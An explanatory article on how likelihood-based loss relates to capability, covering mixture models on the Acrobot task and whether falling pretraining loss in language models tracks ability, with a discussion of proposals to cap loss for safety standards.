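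The reason is that the recorded angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ as the pendulum passes the top. When the Acrobot slows near there, the next recorded angle may be close to either end of the range. The mixture puts a peak at each end, but a single Gaussian has to cover both, so most of its simulated next angles land in between, where the pendulum can't be. Random actions seldom lift the Acrobot that high, so these moments have little influence on the average likelihood, but they matter a great deal for a planner whose goal is to reach the top.

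On the harder data, likelihood ranked the four models correctly. Kégl and colleagues found that ten-step $R^2$ followed reward most closely overall, which makes sense because the planner looks ten steps ahead. But the single-Gaussian network earned more reward than the fixed-width network despite a much lower $R^2$. Changing the test data did at least as much to make likelihood informative as changing the score would have.

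When Kégl and colleagues replaced the angles with their sines and cosines, the jump disappeared and a mixture was no longer needed. A planner that used only the single-Gaussian network's predicted means earned 98.7% of the available reward, compared with 98.2% when it used the whole distribution. A network trained on squared error earned 96.3%, so training by likelihood appears to have improved the predicted means. All of these results come from one simulated system and one kind of planner, and Kégl and colleagues acknowledge that they may not hold elsewhere.

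Later work treats the mismatch as an established problem. In their survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) classify the proposed remedies and write that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the chosen actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that the mismatch is often tolerable for a single fixed task, because the model can specialize in the states the agent visits during that task, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

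### Next-token loss in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the standard score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the probability is 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats. The average loss over all the tokens in a text is called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

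A language model's loss is the NLL with the preceding text as $x$ and the next token as $y$. Unlike a density, the model assigns probabilities to finitely many tokens, so, as with fixed bins, the loss can't fall below zero and the model can't gain without limit by putting a spike on a recurring token. If 5% of the tokens in a test set are completely predictable and the model has a loss of 1 nat on each, learning to predict them perfectly lowers the average loss by at most 0.05 nats.

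Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, much as the likelihood of a density depends on the units of measurement. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 30 nats on the same passage. If one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses are 1.2 and 1.5 nats per token, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead makes the two comparable.

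### What falling loss is taken to show

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which are language models that have been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the abilities of modern AI come mainly from training a good predictor, or equivalently a good compressor, on a very large amount of data. Pachocki proposes using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

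In theory, likelihood is exactly equivalent to compression. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 q$ bits for a token with probability $q$, so a lower loss means a smaller file. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A million tokens would take about 1.43 million bits at a loss of 0.99 and 1.10 million at 0.76.

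In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the published losses, excluding the loss of an internal OpenAI model. All the losses were measured on one fixed test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The geometric mean of the probabilities the models assigned to the correct tokens therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

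This is good evidence that OpenAI's models have become much better at predicting its code, but weaker evidence that they have become more capable in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the figures. Newer models also train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without improving them as much elsewhere.

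The loss alone also isn't enough to predict which abilities a model will have. In a post, Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but is extrapolating from what earlier models could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Where loss and ability diverge

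Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models' abilities grew a lot in that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, accelerated by 90% in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly then. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

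Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The Japanese news report oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from the reply, including these for OpenAI's models on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
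| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points lower than o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

The loss describes a model before reinforcement learning and the index describes it afterwards, so part of the disagreement comes from comparing two stages of the same model. These figures therefore don't show that loss is a bad measure of the base models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But people use the finished model, and the loss leaves out a large part of what makes that model useful.

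In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences in tokens, and used this loss and the release date to predict the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. The fit explained 90% of the variance. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

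The release date is a proxy for everything that improved apart from the base model's loss, so the study can't separate the effect of better reinforcement learning from that of, for example, longer reasoning or more training on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The study does weaken the objection about code, because losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material correlated strongly across the models, and the choice among them hardly changed the result.

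Ivanov also gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be arbitrarily capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there.

The gap between loss and ability matters in practice because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. If the trend in open models held for the leading companies, a cap on loss alone would slow progress by about half. Ivanov doubts the trend would carry over that closely, since a cap would push developers to improve their models in other ways. According to oaoage, Anthropic raises the same concern and adds that developers could change the measured loss by adjusting the training data or the test format.
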